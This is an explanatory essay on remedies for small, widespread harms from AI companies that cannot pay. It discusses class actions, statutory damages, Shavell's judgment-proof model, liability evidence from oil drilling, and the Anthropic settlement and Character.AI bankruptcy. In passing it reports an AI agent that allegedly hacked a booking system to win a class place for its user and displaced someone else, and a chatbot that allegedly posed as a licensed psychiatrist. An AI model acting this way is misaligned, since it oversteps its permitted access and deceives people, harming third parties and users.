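# Remedies for widespread small harms from AI systems when the company cannot pay

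## What are diffuse AI harms, and when can a company not pay for them?

A diffuse harm is spread over many people, each of whom loses too little to be worth suing over alone. AI companies can cause such harm on a large scale because one model or database can affect millions of people in the same way. Many of these companies are also young, spend more than they earn, and own little that a court could seize. The usual legal remedy is to make the wrongdoer pay damages, but this fails when a company is judgment-proof, meaning that it owns too little to pay what a court could order.

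Judges and economists look for two things in a remedy, compensation and deterrence. Compensation repays victims for their losses. Deterrence means that the prospect of a penalty or payment makes a company more careful beforehand. In a simple case, one payment achieves both. When a driver who dents a parked car pays for the repair, the owner is compensated, and the prospect of paying keeps other drivers careful. One payment does not achieve both when the wrongdoer cannot afford it or when the money goes to someone other than the victims.

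### Small losses, many people

Clearview AI is a familiar example. It collected billions of photographs of faces from public websites and sells searches of them, mainly to the police. The people in the photographs have lost some control over who can identify them, but few could say what that control was worth. Companion chatbots such as Character.AI raise a similar problem because they store conversations that users would not show to anyone. If one of these services exposed its logs, a few users might face blackmail, while most would suffer embarrassment or unease.

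Other diffuse harms are small losses of money or time. If an error in a scoring model adds $10 a year to the insurance premiums of two million customers, few of them will notice, but together they lose $20 million a year. A subscription app might use a model to work out when each customer is least likely to cancel, or to keep lonely users talking for longer than they meant to, so that each person loses a few dollars or hours. AI agents, which act on websites and accounts for their users, can also cause small harms. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes an Australian who asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped someone else. Few people would sue over a place in a fitness class, but an agent with a million users could do the same thing many times.

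The AI lawsuits that draw the most attention involve serious injuries to individuals. Axios counted a dozen suits against OpenAI, with allegations including wrongful death and mental distress. A bereaved family has a strong reason to sue, and a lawyer can expect a large award if the case succeeds.

Scholars of AI liability have mostly focused on disasters. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) examines how far tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, can govern the most advanced AI systems. Its examples are a computer worm that escapes from a laboratory and damages millions of machines, a model that hacks into bank accounts to make money, and a criminal who builds a worm with a poorly guarded model. The paper points out that a company's resources limit what victims can collect, and separately notes, but only briefly, that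 harm spread among many victims is hard to litigate. Victims face both problems when a company that cannot pay causes diffuse harm.

"Diffuse" can also mean something vaguer, such as slow damage to culture or public debate. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, sorts AI risks by their complexity and by how long they take to unfold, a scheme she takes from Louis Pauly. Private insurers cope best when victims are easy to find and their losses easy to count, and worst with slow, society-wide damage. The harms discussed here are closer to the kind insurers handle well. Nobody could list the victims of a degraded public debate, but someone could, with effort, list the people in a face database or the customers whom a model overcharged, and a court could then pay each of them.

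### Why small claims go unbrought, and what a class action changes

Suing individually over a ten-dollar loss costs far more than the loss itself. Lawyers for the authors who sued Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, for copyright infringement charged between $550 and $2,250 an hour, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). At the lower rate, ten dollars buys about a minute of a lawyer's time. The fee for filing a case in a US federal court is about $400 on its own. Many victims also would not know whom to sue. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that someone whose bank login a criminal steals with the help of AI may never learn that AI played a part. So victims sensibly don't sue, and the company pays nothing, however large their combined losses.

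A class action is one lawsuit on behalf of many people with similar claims. A judge first decides whether the claims are alike enough to "certify" the class. Members receive notice, and those who do not opt out are bound by the result. The judge must find any settlement fair, reasonable and adequate. The lawyers are paid from the common fund, and federal courts in the western United States treat 25 percent as the usual starting point, though they often go lower when the fund is very large. The two million overcharged customers had no case worth bringing one by one, but together they represent a $20 million fund for a single year's losses and a fee of up to $5 million, so a good law firm will take the case.

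Customers may not see much of the money, because most class members never file a claim. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) cites estimates that average participation is below 10 percent. Depending on the terms, the leftover money may go to charity, or a court may have to decide where it goes. The company has then paid in full, which helps deter future harm, but most of the victims have received nothing.

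Finding people also costs money. In the Anthropic case, the settlement administrator sent notices to 594,945 potential class members and expected to spend about $15 million, or roughly $25 per person. That work included tracing who owned the rights to old books. A company that already has its customers' email addresses should be able to reach them for much less, though a ten-dollar award still leaves little room for overheads.

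### How fixed sums turn small wrongs into huge totals

Loss is also hard to prove, since the people in a face database have no bill or receipt to show a court. In some fields, legislators have addressed this with statutory damages, which are sums set in advance that a victim can claim without proving any loss.

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which covers face scans, fingerprints and similar data, is a prominent example. Its damages section, *740 ILCS 14/20*, requires a company that breaks the law intentionally or recklessly to pay each victim $5,000 or their actual loss, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. For negligent violations, the $5,000 drops to $1,000. At those rates, a company that unlawfully scanned a million Illinois faces would owe between $1 billion and $5 billion, regardless of how much it earned from the scans.

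The amount a company owes can depend heavily on what counts as one violation. Reginald Clay, who sued the Union Pacific railroad, alleged that he had scanned his fingerprint about 1,500 times to enter its facilities. Duane Morris' *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively* puts his claim at $7.5 million, or $5,000 a scan. In August 2024, Illinois amended its Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) to allow each person at most one recovery. In April 2026, a federal appeals court held that this cap also applies to cases that were pending when Illinois amended the act. According to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (2026), the court reasoned that the amendment changed only the available damages, not the standards of liability.

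US copyright law similarly sets a fixed range of damages for each work, from $750 to $30,000 for ordinary infringement and up to $150,000 for willful infringement. The settlement with Anthropic covered 482,460 books. Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* calculates total damages of about $360 million at the minimum and $72 billion at the maximum. With a range that wide, nobody could say in advance whether the company could survive paying the damages. Fixed sums also make some claims worth bringing alone, unlike claims for ten-dollar losses. Writer Beware reports that 100 authors and publishers left the Anthropic settlement and filed their own suits.

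Critics object that such totals coerce defendants. When a judge certified the class against Anthropic, the nonprofit Authors Alliance (2025) urged the appeals court to step in. It argued that the company, with tens of billions of dollars at stake, would settle to avoid "potentially ruinous liability", and courts would never resolve the underlying questions about AI and copyright. Anthropic had also argued that the enormous potential damages should rule out a class. According to JURIST's *US federal judge certifies class action against Anthropic over AI training piracy* (2025), the judge rejected this argument, relying on precedent that refusing a class on such grounds would defeat the purpose of the class action rules.

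Without class actions, a company that slightly wrongs many people would usually escape liability. But legislators set the range of statutory damages, and the total can be many times the victims' real losses. A company may therefore be able to pay for the harm it did but not the damages the statute allows. The judge who approved the Anthropic settlement cited earlier warnings that a multi-billion-dollar verdict of this kind might violate the defendant's right to due process. In practice, the statutory maximum serves mainly as a bargaining threat. The authors who sued Anthropic settled for about $3,000 a book, which is four times the usual minimum and 2 percent of the maximum.

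### Short of cash, or worthless

A company may be unable to pay for several reasons, which often occur together. Start-ups raise money from investors every year or two and spend it on computing power and salaries, so they may have only enough cash for a few months of costs when a court rules against them. They may also have pledged their chips, patents and customer contracts as security for loans. In a bankruptcy, those lenders collect first, and the victims wait behind them as unsecured creditors, meaning that the company owes them money but has pledged them no assets.

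Much of a young company's value comes from expected growth. If investors pay $50 million for a tenth of a firm that has never made a profit, they value the whole at $500 million, but the firm owns nothing that a court officer could sell for that price. Limited liability means that shareholders can lose only what they invested, so victims ordinarily cannot claim a founder's house or the money in a rich parent company's accounts.

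Suppose two companies each hold $20 million in cash and each owe their victims $100 million. Investors value the first at $500 million because its product is selling. The second has lost its customers, and nobody would buy it. The first company is short of cash but can still pay in full if it gets time, finds new investors or gives the victims part ownership. If a court demanded the whole sum within a month, it might destroy the value that could have paid them. More time would not help the second company's victims. Any money beyond their share of the $20 million must come from someone else or from a fund built up before the harm occurred.

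It can be hard for a court to tell whether a company is able to pay. A private company's valuation is based on what a few investors last paid for shares, and a large judgment may deter new investors. A defendant in settlement talks also has good reason to look poorer than it is.

### A company that could afford it

Anthropic was in the stronger position when it settled in 2025. A judge had ruled that training AI on lawfully acquired books was fair use, which needs no permission, but that downloading pirated copies was not, and he had set a trial on the piracy. Anthropic was still unprofitable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement*. But it had just raised $13 billion from investors who valued it at $183 billion, and it expected revenue of at least $5 billion over the following year, according to Nolan (2025) in *Anthropic reaches $1.5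 Billion settlement with authors in landmark copyright case*. The $1.5 billion settlement was nearly a third of that revenue and less than 1 percent of the valuation.

The Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* lists four installments: two of $300 million, tied to the court's two stages of approval, and two of $450 million, due in September 2026 and September 2027. The total was fixed, but the timing of the last two payments depended on Anthropic's finances. The third was subject to financing, and the fourth would fall due early if Anthropic reached certain funding milestones. In November 2026 Anthropic listed its shares and raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The listing made the balance due within 30 days.

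Rightsholders filed claims for 91.3 percent of the books, an unusually high share. After lawyers' fees of about $101.6 million and other costs, Writer Beware puts the payout at $3,127 for each book with a claim. Authors whose publishers still hold rights must usually split that equally with the publisher. The administrator scheduled the first payments, about 70 percent of the total, for the week of November 23, 2026, about fifteen months after the two sides signed their initial terms.

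Luke McDonagh, a law professor at the London School of Economics, told Nolan that a firm as highly valued as Anthropic could manage a payment of this size, but that smaller firms might find it harder. At the same rate, a start-up worth $200 million that had copied the same books would have owed more than seven times its value.

### Four ways to close the gap

If a company has value but little cash, victims can receive an equity stake, as in the Clearview AI settlement, and sell it if the company does well. Another remedy is a compensation trust, a separate fund run by trustees that takes over the company's liabilities and pays claims over the years as money comes in. Compulsory liability insurance requires a company to buy coverage before anything goes wrong, so the insurer can pay victims even if the company turns out to be worthless. Disgorgement is an order to give up the gains of wrongdoing,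 regardless of what the victims lost, and it can extend to an AI company's models.

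## Why does a company that cannot pay take too little care?

A company that cannot pay for the harm it causes has less reason to prevent it. The economist Steven Shavell explained why in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), using a formal model that starts from the fact that nobody can lose more than they own. To a person with $30,000, a judgment for $100,000 is no worse than one for $30,000. The victim bears the other $70,000, so that amount gives the person who caused the harm no reason to take more care.

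### Liability stops at what the company owns

In Shavell's model, a company spends x on care, an accident would cause a loss of L, and the chance of an accident is p(x). Each extra dollar spent on care lowers that chance, but by less than the dollar before. The best amount of care for society minimizes x + p(x)L, the cost of care plus the expected harm. At that amount, the last dollar of care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm.

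Now suppose the company owns only y, which is less than L, and is strictly liable, meaning it must pay for any accident it causes, however careful it was. It cannot lose more than y in an accident, so it chooses the level of care that minimizes x + p(x)y. If its assets would cover a quarter of the loss, it stops spending on care when another dollar would still prevent about four dollars of expected harm. Poorer companies stop sooner, and Shavell showed that below a certain level of assets they take no care at all.

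The cap on losses can also lead companies to enter businesses they should avoid. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering a nuclear plant. An accident could cause billions of dollars in losses, but the utility can lose only its $100 million. It may therefore build the plant when a coal-fired one would cost society less, and then spend too little on safety.

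The problem is milder under a negligence rule, which makes a company pay only if it took less care than it should have. Enough care then removes the liability altogether, whereas under strict liability it only lowers the chance of having to pay. A company therefore has a stronger reason to take that much care, even if its assets are worth less than the harm it might cause. But careful companies pay nothing for the accidents that still happen, so the victims receive nothing, and even rich companies may do too much of the risky activity.

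### A $10 million precaution

Suppose a company is worth $50 million, counting its cash, its equipment and the value of its future business. It sells an app to 20 million users. There is a 20 percent chance that a fault in the app will cost each user $10, or $200 million in all. The company could cut that chance to 10 percent by spending $10 million.

The precaution costs $10 million and reduces expected harm from $40 million to $20 million, so society gains $10 million from it.

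But the company does better financially by skipping the precaution, even under strict liability. If it is careless, it has a 20 percent chance of losing its $50 million, an expected loss of $10 million. If it is careful, it spends $10 million and has a 10 percent chance of losing the remaining $40 million, for an expected total of $14 million. Skipping the precaution therefore saves the owners $4 million on average but costs users $14 million, because the harm becomes more likely and the company could not pay for most of it.

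Under strict liability, a company would need more than $90 million before this precaution was worth paying for. Under negligence the threshold is $50 million, because a company that spent $10 million on the precaution would owe no damages. That lower threshold depends on whether a court can determine which precautions a careful company would have taken, which is difficult when few people outside the company understand how its product works.

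The company may also launch an app whose expected harm exceeds its benefits. Suppose the app would earn the company $15 million before any damages and would benefit no one else. The company expects to lose only $10 million if it is careless, so it launches the app, although the expected harm is $40 million.

### When most victims never claim

A rich company may also skip the precaution if few of its victims claim. Suppose a company has billions of dollars, enough to pay for all $200 million of harm, but its users claim only a quarter of that. Its expected cost is then $10 million if it is careless (20 percent of $50 million) and $15 million if it is careful ($10 million plus 10 percent of $50 million).

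Low participation in a class action does not weaken a company's incentive to take care when the company pays a fixed total, as Anthropic did. Low participation matters more when a company pays only for the claims it receives, or when victims never find out who harmed them.

When victims claim only part of the harm, the standard answer is to multiply the damages. If they claim a quarter of it, a court can award four times their losses, so that the company expects to pay for all of it. Polinsky and Shavell argue in *Punitive Damages* (1998) that, for deterrence, courts should ordinarily award extra damages if, and only if, the wrongdoer had a significant chance of escaping liability. Multiplying by four corrects the rich company's decision but has no effect on the company worth $50 million, because it would already lose everything it owned.

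| Company | Expected cost if careless | Expected cost if careful | Takes the precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, all harm claimed | $40 million | $30 million | Yes |
| Rich, a quarter claimed | $10 million | $15 million | No |
| Rich, a quarter claimed, damages multiplied by four | $40 million | $30 million | Yes |
| Worth $50 million, in any of these cases | $10 million | $14 million | No |

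Statutory damages can act as a rough multiplier on actual losses, since $1,000 for a face scan is more than most people lose by it. But a company worth $50 million has the same amount to lose whether it owes $1 billion or $5 billion.

Other remedies can also deal with under-claiming. Richard Craswell argues in *Deterrence and Damages* that multiplying damages is almost never necessary, because other remedies can deter just as well, often with smaller sums. Under a negligence rule, for example, only careless companies would have to pay damages. The rich company would then compare an expected $10 million in damages with a $10 million precaution, and damages slightly above the amount claimed would be enough to make it take the precaution.

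Changing the size of the award does not help when the company lacks the money. Either someone else's money has to be at risk, such as an insurer's, or a regulator has to order the precaution directly. Shavell points out two limits of direct regulation. The regulator has to know which precautions are worth taking, and a company that follows the rules still does not pay for the remaining harm, so it may do too much of the risky activity.

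### Gambling near insolvency

A start-up with little cash and a $500 million valuation has more to lose than its cash. If a judgment would cost its investors the whole company, they have reason to count the full $200 million of harm, and the precaution is worth taking. That reason weakens as the company loses value.

Suppose a company has $50 million left and owes $60 million. If it closed today, its creditors would get all of the money and its owners nothing. Its managers could instead try what economists call gambling for resurrection and spend the $50 million on a rushed product. The product has a one-in-five chance of bringing in $150 million and will otherwise bring in nothing. On average it returns $30 million, so it is a bad investment. But if it succeeds, the owners keep $90 million after paying the debts, and if it fails, they are no worse off. Their expected gain is $18 million,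 while the amount the creditors can expect falls from $50 million to $12 million.

Cutting safety spending is a similar gamble, because it usually makes harm more likely but not certain. *Down the Tubes* (Ohlrogge 2023) describes owners and managers who believe that the company will fail unless they divert money from compliance to more urgent needs. People who expect to lose everything anyway care little about future fines. The threat of prison for knowingly breaking environmental laws makes many managers cautious, but they also tend to lose their jobs when a company goes bankrupt.

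The effect may not always be strong. Lenders write conditions into their loans to limit risk-taking, and Ohlrogge cites studies that disagree about whether companies near insolvency make riskier investments. He also cites a theoretical paper by Beard (1990), which showed that such a company might take too much care, because the money it spends on safety would otherwise have gone largely to its creditors. The $10 million precaution shows Beard's effect on a small scale. There is a one-in-ten chance that the users would have taken that money anyway, so the precaution costs the owners $9 million on average. The $1 million saving is too small to change their decision.

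Ohlrogge studied about 350 US companies that went bankrupt and held permits to release pollutants into public waterways. He matched each of their facilities with five similar ones whose owners did not go bankrupt. As the companies approached bankruptcy, their rate of permit violations rose by about 50 percent compared with four or more years earlier. Violations of at least double the permitted limit rose by about 75 percent in the last two years before bankruptcy. After the companies filed, compliance quickly returned to its earlier level and stayed there for those that reorganized and carried on. Bad management alone would not explain why the same companies improved so soon after filing.

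The study does not fully separate the two remaining explanations. Owners with nothing left to lose may not have wanted to spend money on compliance, or the company may not have had the money. Compliance worsened most in the companies with the thinnest capital and the least cash, which fits both explanations. A start-up that is running out of money could have both problems.

A company in financial trouble may still take care when someone else has money at stake. Ohlrogge describes a study by Feinstein (1989) of nuclear power plants, the industry in Shavell's example. Feinstein found no rise in safety violations as the owners' credit ratings fell. US law requires those plants to carry large amounts of insurance, and insurers charge more for riskier plants.

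### Reputation and customers

A common objection is that companies have reasons to be careful that do not depend on courts. In one survey that Ohlrogge cites, 90 percent of chemical manufacturers said they took steps to tell the public about their environmental compliance. Managers interviewed for another study worried that local people would oppose their next permit if their company got a bad reputation, and about half said they felt a moral duty to follow the rules.

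It is harder to show how much reputational loss adds to legal penalties. Karpoff and colleagues (2005) found that when the press reported alleged environmental violations, companies' market value fell by about as much as the penalties they later paid, which suggests that investors expected little reputational loss. Ohlrogge notes that the penalties often came long after the news, so the comparison may understate that loss.

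Trout (2025), who works for an AI insurance company, argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that market forces discipline a company much less when its accidents hurt outsiders than when they hurt its customers. The people in Clearview AI's database cannot take their business elsewhere because they are not its customers, who are mostly police forces. The person who lost a place in a fitness class to someone else's AI agent was not the agent's customer either.

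Even customers can only punish a company for harm they notice. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (Amir, Chriki and Omer, 2024) examines AI tools that give legal advice to people who cannot afford a lawyer. Early-stage companies with little money can offer such a tool to thousands of people at low cost. Most users get adequate advice, and those who don't may be unable to tell, so a provider gains little by reducing its errors. Customers are even less able to punish a company for a $10 loss they don't notice.

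In the example of the $50 million company, customers who left after the harm would not affect the decision, because the company would already have lost everything. To influence it, customers would have to reward safety beforehand. The company would take the precaution if advertising it brought in about $4.5 million of extra profit, but that requires users to understand the precaution and believe that the company has taken it.

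### What happened when Texas made drillers cover their costs

Texas oil drilling is a good test of Shavell's argument. Operators must plug their wells when production ends, to keep pollution out of groundwater and methane out of the air. Some went bankrupt instead and left the state with "orphan" wells. In June 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every operator to post a bond or buy insurance against these costs. The rule took effect for each company when its annual license came up for renewal, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state regulator had assigned the renewal months, so companies could not choose when to comply.

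*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) uses this staggered start to measure the rule's effects. According to its online appendix, 14.9 percent of established operators left the industry in the year the rule took effect, compared with 9.2 percent the year before and 5.5 percent the year after. In the year the rule took effect, 28.3 percent of the smallest fifth of companies left, compared with 7.1 percent of the largest fifth, whose exit rate was almost the same as the year before.

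Environmental results also improved. Companies leaving the industry orphaned 65 percent fewer wells per lease they had operated, and the number of wells orphaned each month fell from about 16 to about 3. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about a quarter overall and by a third among the smaller 80 percent of companies. Large drillers showed no meaningful change, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019).

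Blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well, fell by 69 percent. Boomhower still found a fall of 51 percent after accounting for the change in neighboring Louisiana, which had not adopted the rule. The blowout figures are statewide totals, so they cannot show which companies became safer.

Some of the improvement came from drillers who took more care and some from drillers who stopped. Many small companies cut production, those with the worst records left, and larger companies with better records took over most of the output. Boomhower also found less high-cost production, which may have been doing more harm than good. These results fit both parts of Shavell's argument, but they make it hard to tell how much any one driller changed its habits.

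A company with 100 or more wells had to post a bond of only $250,000, according to the Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift*. Plugging 100 wells costs $2 million even at $20,000 a well, the bottom of the usual range. Although the bond requirement covered only part of the possible cost, it was enough to push out many small drillers.

### Subsidiaries, buyers and lenders

Companies can also choose to keep few assets where the risk is. A parent company can put a dangerous plant in a subsidiary that owns little else, and limited liability normally protects the rest of the group. The US Supreme Court strengthened that protection in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998). Some federal appeals courts had made parents pay to clean up an insolvent subsidiary's toxic sites if they controlled the subsidiary or could have done so. The Supreme Court limited this liability to parents that had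 run the polluting site themselves.

*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) compared plants in regions where the ruling changed the law with plants in regions that already had the narrower rule. Over the next five years, toxic ground pollution rose by 5 to 9 percent more at the first group. Those plants also cut pollution-reducing changes to their production processes by 15 to 17 percent. Output and employment did not change measurably, so the extra pollution came from less care rather than more activity. The effect was concentrated in the less solvent subsidiaries, where the parent's liability mattered most. It was also fairly small, which suggests that permits, habit and reputation kept most pollution controls in place.

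Corporate structure may matter beyond that one ruling. The Strategic Management Society's *New Study Suggests Major Chemical Corporations Hide Most Polluting Activities in Subsidiaries* reports that each extra layer in a corporate group was associated with 39 percent higher toxic emissions. This is only a correlation, and groups with dirtier businesses may simply have more layers.

A company can also sell a risky asset to a buyer that could never pay. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, covers oil and gas wells in four US states from 1992 to 2023. According to the NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), about 8 percent of wells change operators in a typical year, and low-value wells tend to go to smaller companies. Five years after a sale, wells that had stopped producing were 5 percentage points less likely to be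 plugged than wells that had not changed hands. Some of these sales make sense because a small operator with lower costs can keep an old well producing longer. Others let a rich company pass its cleanup costs to a buyer that can walk away without paying them. An AI company could similarly sell an old product, along with its users' data, to a buyer with no money.

Other courts have made liability harder to escape. In 2009, in *United States v. Apex Oil*, a federal appeals court in the Midwest held that a company's duty to clean up pollution survives reorganization in bankruptcy. NYU Law's *Better Living Through Bankruptcy* describes a second study by Ohlrogge, which found that companies operating only in that court's region then cut their on-site toxic releases by 12 to 30 percent. Many of their lenders also added stricter conditions on toxic waste to loans. *Environmental Liabilities, Borrowing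 Costs, and Pollution Prevention Activities* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022) found that financially stressed companies across the country faced tighter credit after the ruling and did more to prevent pollution. If companies outside the region also responded to the ruling, comparing them with companies inside it would understate the ruling's effect.

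## What do victims get from an ordinary bankruptcy?

If a company cannot pay and nobody arranges another remedy, its victims usually have to make their claims in an ordinary bankruptcy. They share what the company owns with its lenders, suppliers and tax collectors, and people with small claims often get nothing. Character.AI's bankruptcy, filed in October 2026, involves a few families with terrible losses and millions of users whose private conversations were up for sale.

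### The steps of a Chapter 11 case

American companies that want to keep operating while they deal with their debts usually file under Chapter 11 of the Bankruptcy Code. The filing triggers an "automatic stay", which immediately halts most lawsuits and debt collection. Without it, the creditors who sued first could take everything. Government agencies can keep enforcing safety and consumer laws, but they cannot collect money judgments outside the bankruptcy. The company's managers usually stay in charge under a judge's supervision.

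Creditors file claims by a deadline that the court sets, and those who miss it usually lose their right to payment. Victims who have not sued can file too, because the law counts disputed and uncertain debts as claims. The company must directly notify the creditors it knows about, but it can notify unknown ones by publishing a notice. A judge may let one person file for a whole class but does not have to.

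Meanwhile, the company either reorganizes or sells its assets. In a sale under section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code, it usually signs up an opening bidder, called a stalking horse, whose offer sets the minimum price for an auction. The judge must then approve the winner. The buyer normally takes the assets "free and clear" of old claims, so creditors can collect from the sale money but not from the buyer.

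Secured lenders collect first, from the assets pledged to them. Next come the costs of the case, such as lawyers' fees, and priority claims, such as recent wages and taxes. Unsecured creditors, including most victims, divide the rest in proportion to their claims. Shareholders normally get something only if every creditor has received full payment. Suppose a company sells everything it has for $60 million:

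| Creditor, in order of payment | Amount owed | Amount received |
|---|---|---|
| Secured lender | $25 million | $25 million |
| Costs of the case | $15 million | $15 million |
| Wages and taxes | $5 million | $5 million |
| Suppliers (unsecured) | $50 million | $5 million |
| Victims (unsecured) | $100 million | $10 million |

Suppliers and victims rank equally, so both get 10 cents on the dollar. If two million victims lost $50 each, each gets $5, less the cost of finding and paying them.

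Low participation makes this worse for the victims as a group. If only one victim in ten files a claim, unsecured claims fall to $60 million and every creditor who filed gets 25 cents on the dollar. The victims receive $2.5 million in total and the suppliers $12.5 million. Unclaimed money in a class action with a fixed fund might go to charity, but in a bankruptcy it goes to the other creditors.

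When a company liquidates under Chapter 7 of the Bankruptcy Code, fines and punitive damages rank below ordinary unsecured claims, except for any part that compensates for actual financial loss. A court might treat much of a $1,000 statutory award for a face scan as a penalty and give it this lower rank.

### How Character.AI ran out of money

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play characters, and many of its users were teenagers. Investors valued it at $1 billion in 2023, but it was expensive to run. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) puts its computing costs at $56.1 million for the first eight months of 2026, or about $7 million a month, drawing on 404 Media's account of the chief executive's court declaration. Its total revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month. By August it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, so it would have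 been in trouble even without lawsuits.

In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She alleged that a chatbot had drawn him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. Other families also sued, and early in 2026 the families settled with Character.AI and Google, also a defendant. *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) notes that the sums are undisclosed. State governments were also suing, including Pennsylvania, whose case concerned a chatbot that presented itself as a licensed psychiatrist.

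Legal trouble made Character.ai hard to sell. Its search for a buyer began in August 2025 and drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers (Rijo, 2026). According to the company's banker, buyers liked the product but felt that "the litigation and regulatory overhang on Character was too great".

In September 2026 Disney agreed to pay $20 million, including $7.5 million in advance, for a permanent, non-exclusive license to some of Character.AI's technology. It also hired 66 of the company's 86 employees, according to Rijo's *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney* (2026). Disney expects to spend about $180 million over three years on their pay and retention bonuses, according to Rijo's *Disney budgets $180m for Character.ai staff, $20m for the bankrupt company* (2026). The employees were worth far more to Disney than the technology, and they could leave before creditors sought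 payment. Disney pays them directly, so the company's creditors have no claim on that money.

Google made a similar but much larger deal with Character.AI in August 2024, paying $2.7 billion for a license and hiring the founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. Press reports at the time said much of the money went to buying out shareholders. Little of it could have been left by October 12, 2026, when Character.AI filed for bankruptcy with $59.4 million in cash. AiSeek's *Character.AI Enters Bankruptcy Sale Process* (2026) gives the company's estimates of its assets and liabilities, each between $50 million and $100 million.

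### Selling the app and the chats

Disney did not want the app, the brand, the finished models or the users' data, and the app would probably have closed if nobody else had bid. On November 14 the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, formed the day before, as opening bidder for these assets. The bidder offered to pay $10 million in cash and take on some of the company's debts. Judge Brendan Shannon let it open the auction on condition that the company reveal who was behind it, which turned out to be the New York investment firm Octave Advisors.

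State attorneys general warned the court about the data two days after the bankruptcy filing, and by late November 42 of them opposed the sale. They said the data included chats from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). The states had set nine conditions for any buyer, but the standard sale contract the company filed contained none of them (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). They also asked the judge to exclude certain sensitive data and the models trained on it from the sale, citing earlier cases in which regulators had ordered companies to delete such models (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*). An independent privacy ombudsman is reviewing the sale.

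Smirks and Pangs won the auction on December 1 with a bid worth more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. The company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), gives the total as the value of "cash and other valuable consideration". The cash figure comes from The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The rest probably consists largely of debts that the buyer will take over, as in its opening bid. The creditors owed those debts benefit directly, but only the cash is available to everyone else.

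The court has not yet approved either sale. It has scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8, and the company hopes to complete both deals around December 31. Under the announced terms, the buyer will receive adults' accounts and chat histories, but not accounts belonging to users under 18.

Creditors with recognized claims might do fairly well. The two sales should bring in about $37 million in cash, on top of the $59.4 million. If the company kept losing $8 million to $9 million a month until the end of the year, it would have roughly $75 million left before paying its lawyers and bankers. That could cover much of its estimated debts, but this is a rough calculation, and large claims by the states could change it. Pennsylvania and Kentucky are on the company's list of its 20 largest unsecured creditors.

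### The families and the account holders

The bereaved families had serious claims, lawyers and a rich co-defendant in Google, and they settled nine months before the bankruptcy. A bankrupt company can often recover payments it made to creditors in the 90 days before filing, but that rule does not cover money the families received from Character.AI before mid-July. Character.AI also generally cannot recover payments Google made from its own funds. Any sum Character.AI still owed the families in October would probably be an ordinary unsecured claim.

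The users are in a much weaker position. Character.ai told the court that it did not believe its current and past users, about 163 million people, were creditors entitled to notice of the case. It said that even emailing them would be "cost-prohibitive" (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors*) and planned to inform them through its blog and app instead. Users can still file claims if they learn of the case and believe the company harmed them, but few will.

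The announced sale terms reserve no money for users, and press coverage of the court papers mentions no such reserve. The coverage does not describe the company's liability insurance, so it is unclear whether an insurer helped pay the families or could pay anyone else.

Even if American account holders received all $24.7 million from the sale, each would get a little over a dollar, far less than it cost to notify each potential class member in the Anthropic settlement. Their strongest interest is in controlling what happens to their chats, but the sale uses those chats to help raise money for other creditors.

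The 2025 bankruptcy of the genetic testing company 23andMe is a useful comparison. States wanted the company to get each customer's express consent before selling genetic data. The company called this impractical with 13 million customers, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. Several states dropped their opposition to the sale after the buyer, which 23andMe's founder controlled, accepted safeguards including a permanent right for customers to delete their data. The court then approved it. Victims of an earlier data breach also obtained a settlement of $30 million to $50 million in the bankruptcy. They had organized a class action before the filing, and the company's assets sold for about $305 million.

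A sale free of claims may not bind people who never heard about it. In 2016 a federal appeals court in New York let owners of cars with faulty ignition switches sue the company that had bought General Motors' business in bankruptcy. The old company knew or should have known about the defect but had not directly notified the owners of the sale. A Character.AI user could make a similar argument. But the Delaware court follows a different appeals court, which ruled in 2003 that the buyer of the airline TWA was free of employees' discrimination claims.

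### When creditors can reach other people's money

Courts sometimes set aside limited liability and make a company's owners pay its debts, but usually only when the owners have treated its money as their own or used the company to commit fraud.

Victims have a better chance if they can show that an owner or partner personally did something wrong. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* against Character.AI names Shazeer and De Freitas as defendants alongside the company. The automatic stay normally protects only those who have filed for bankruptcy, so such a case can usually continue against individual defendants after the company files.

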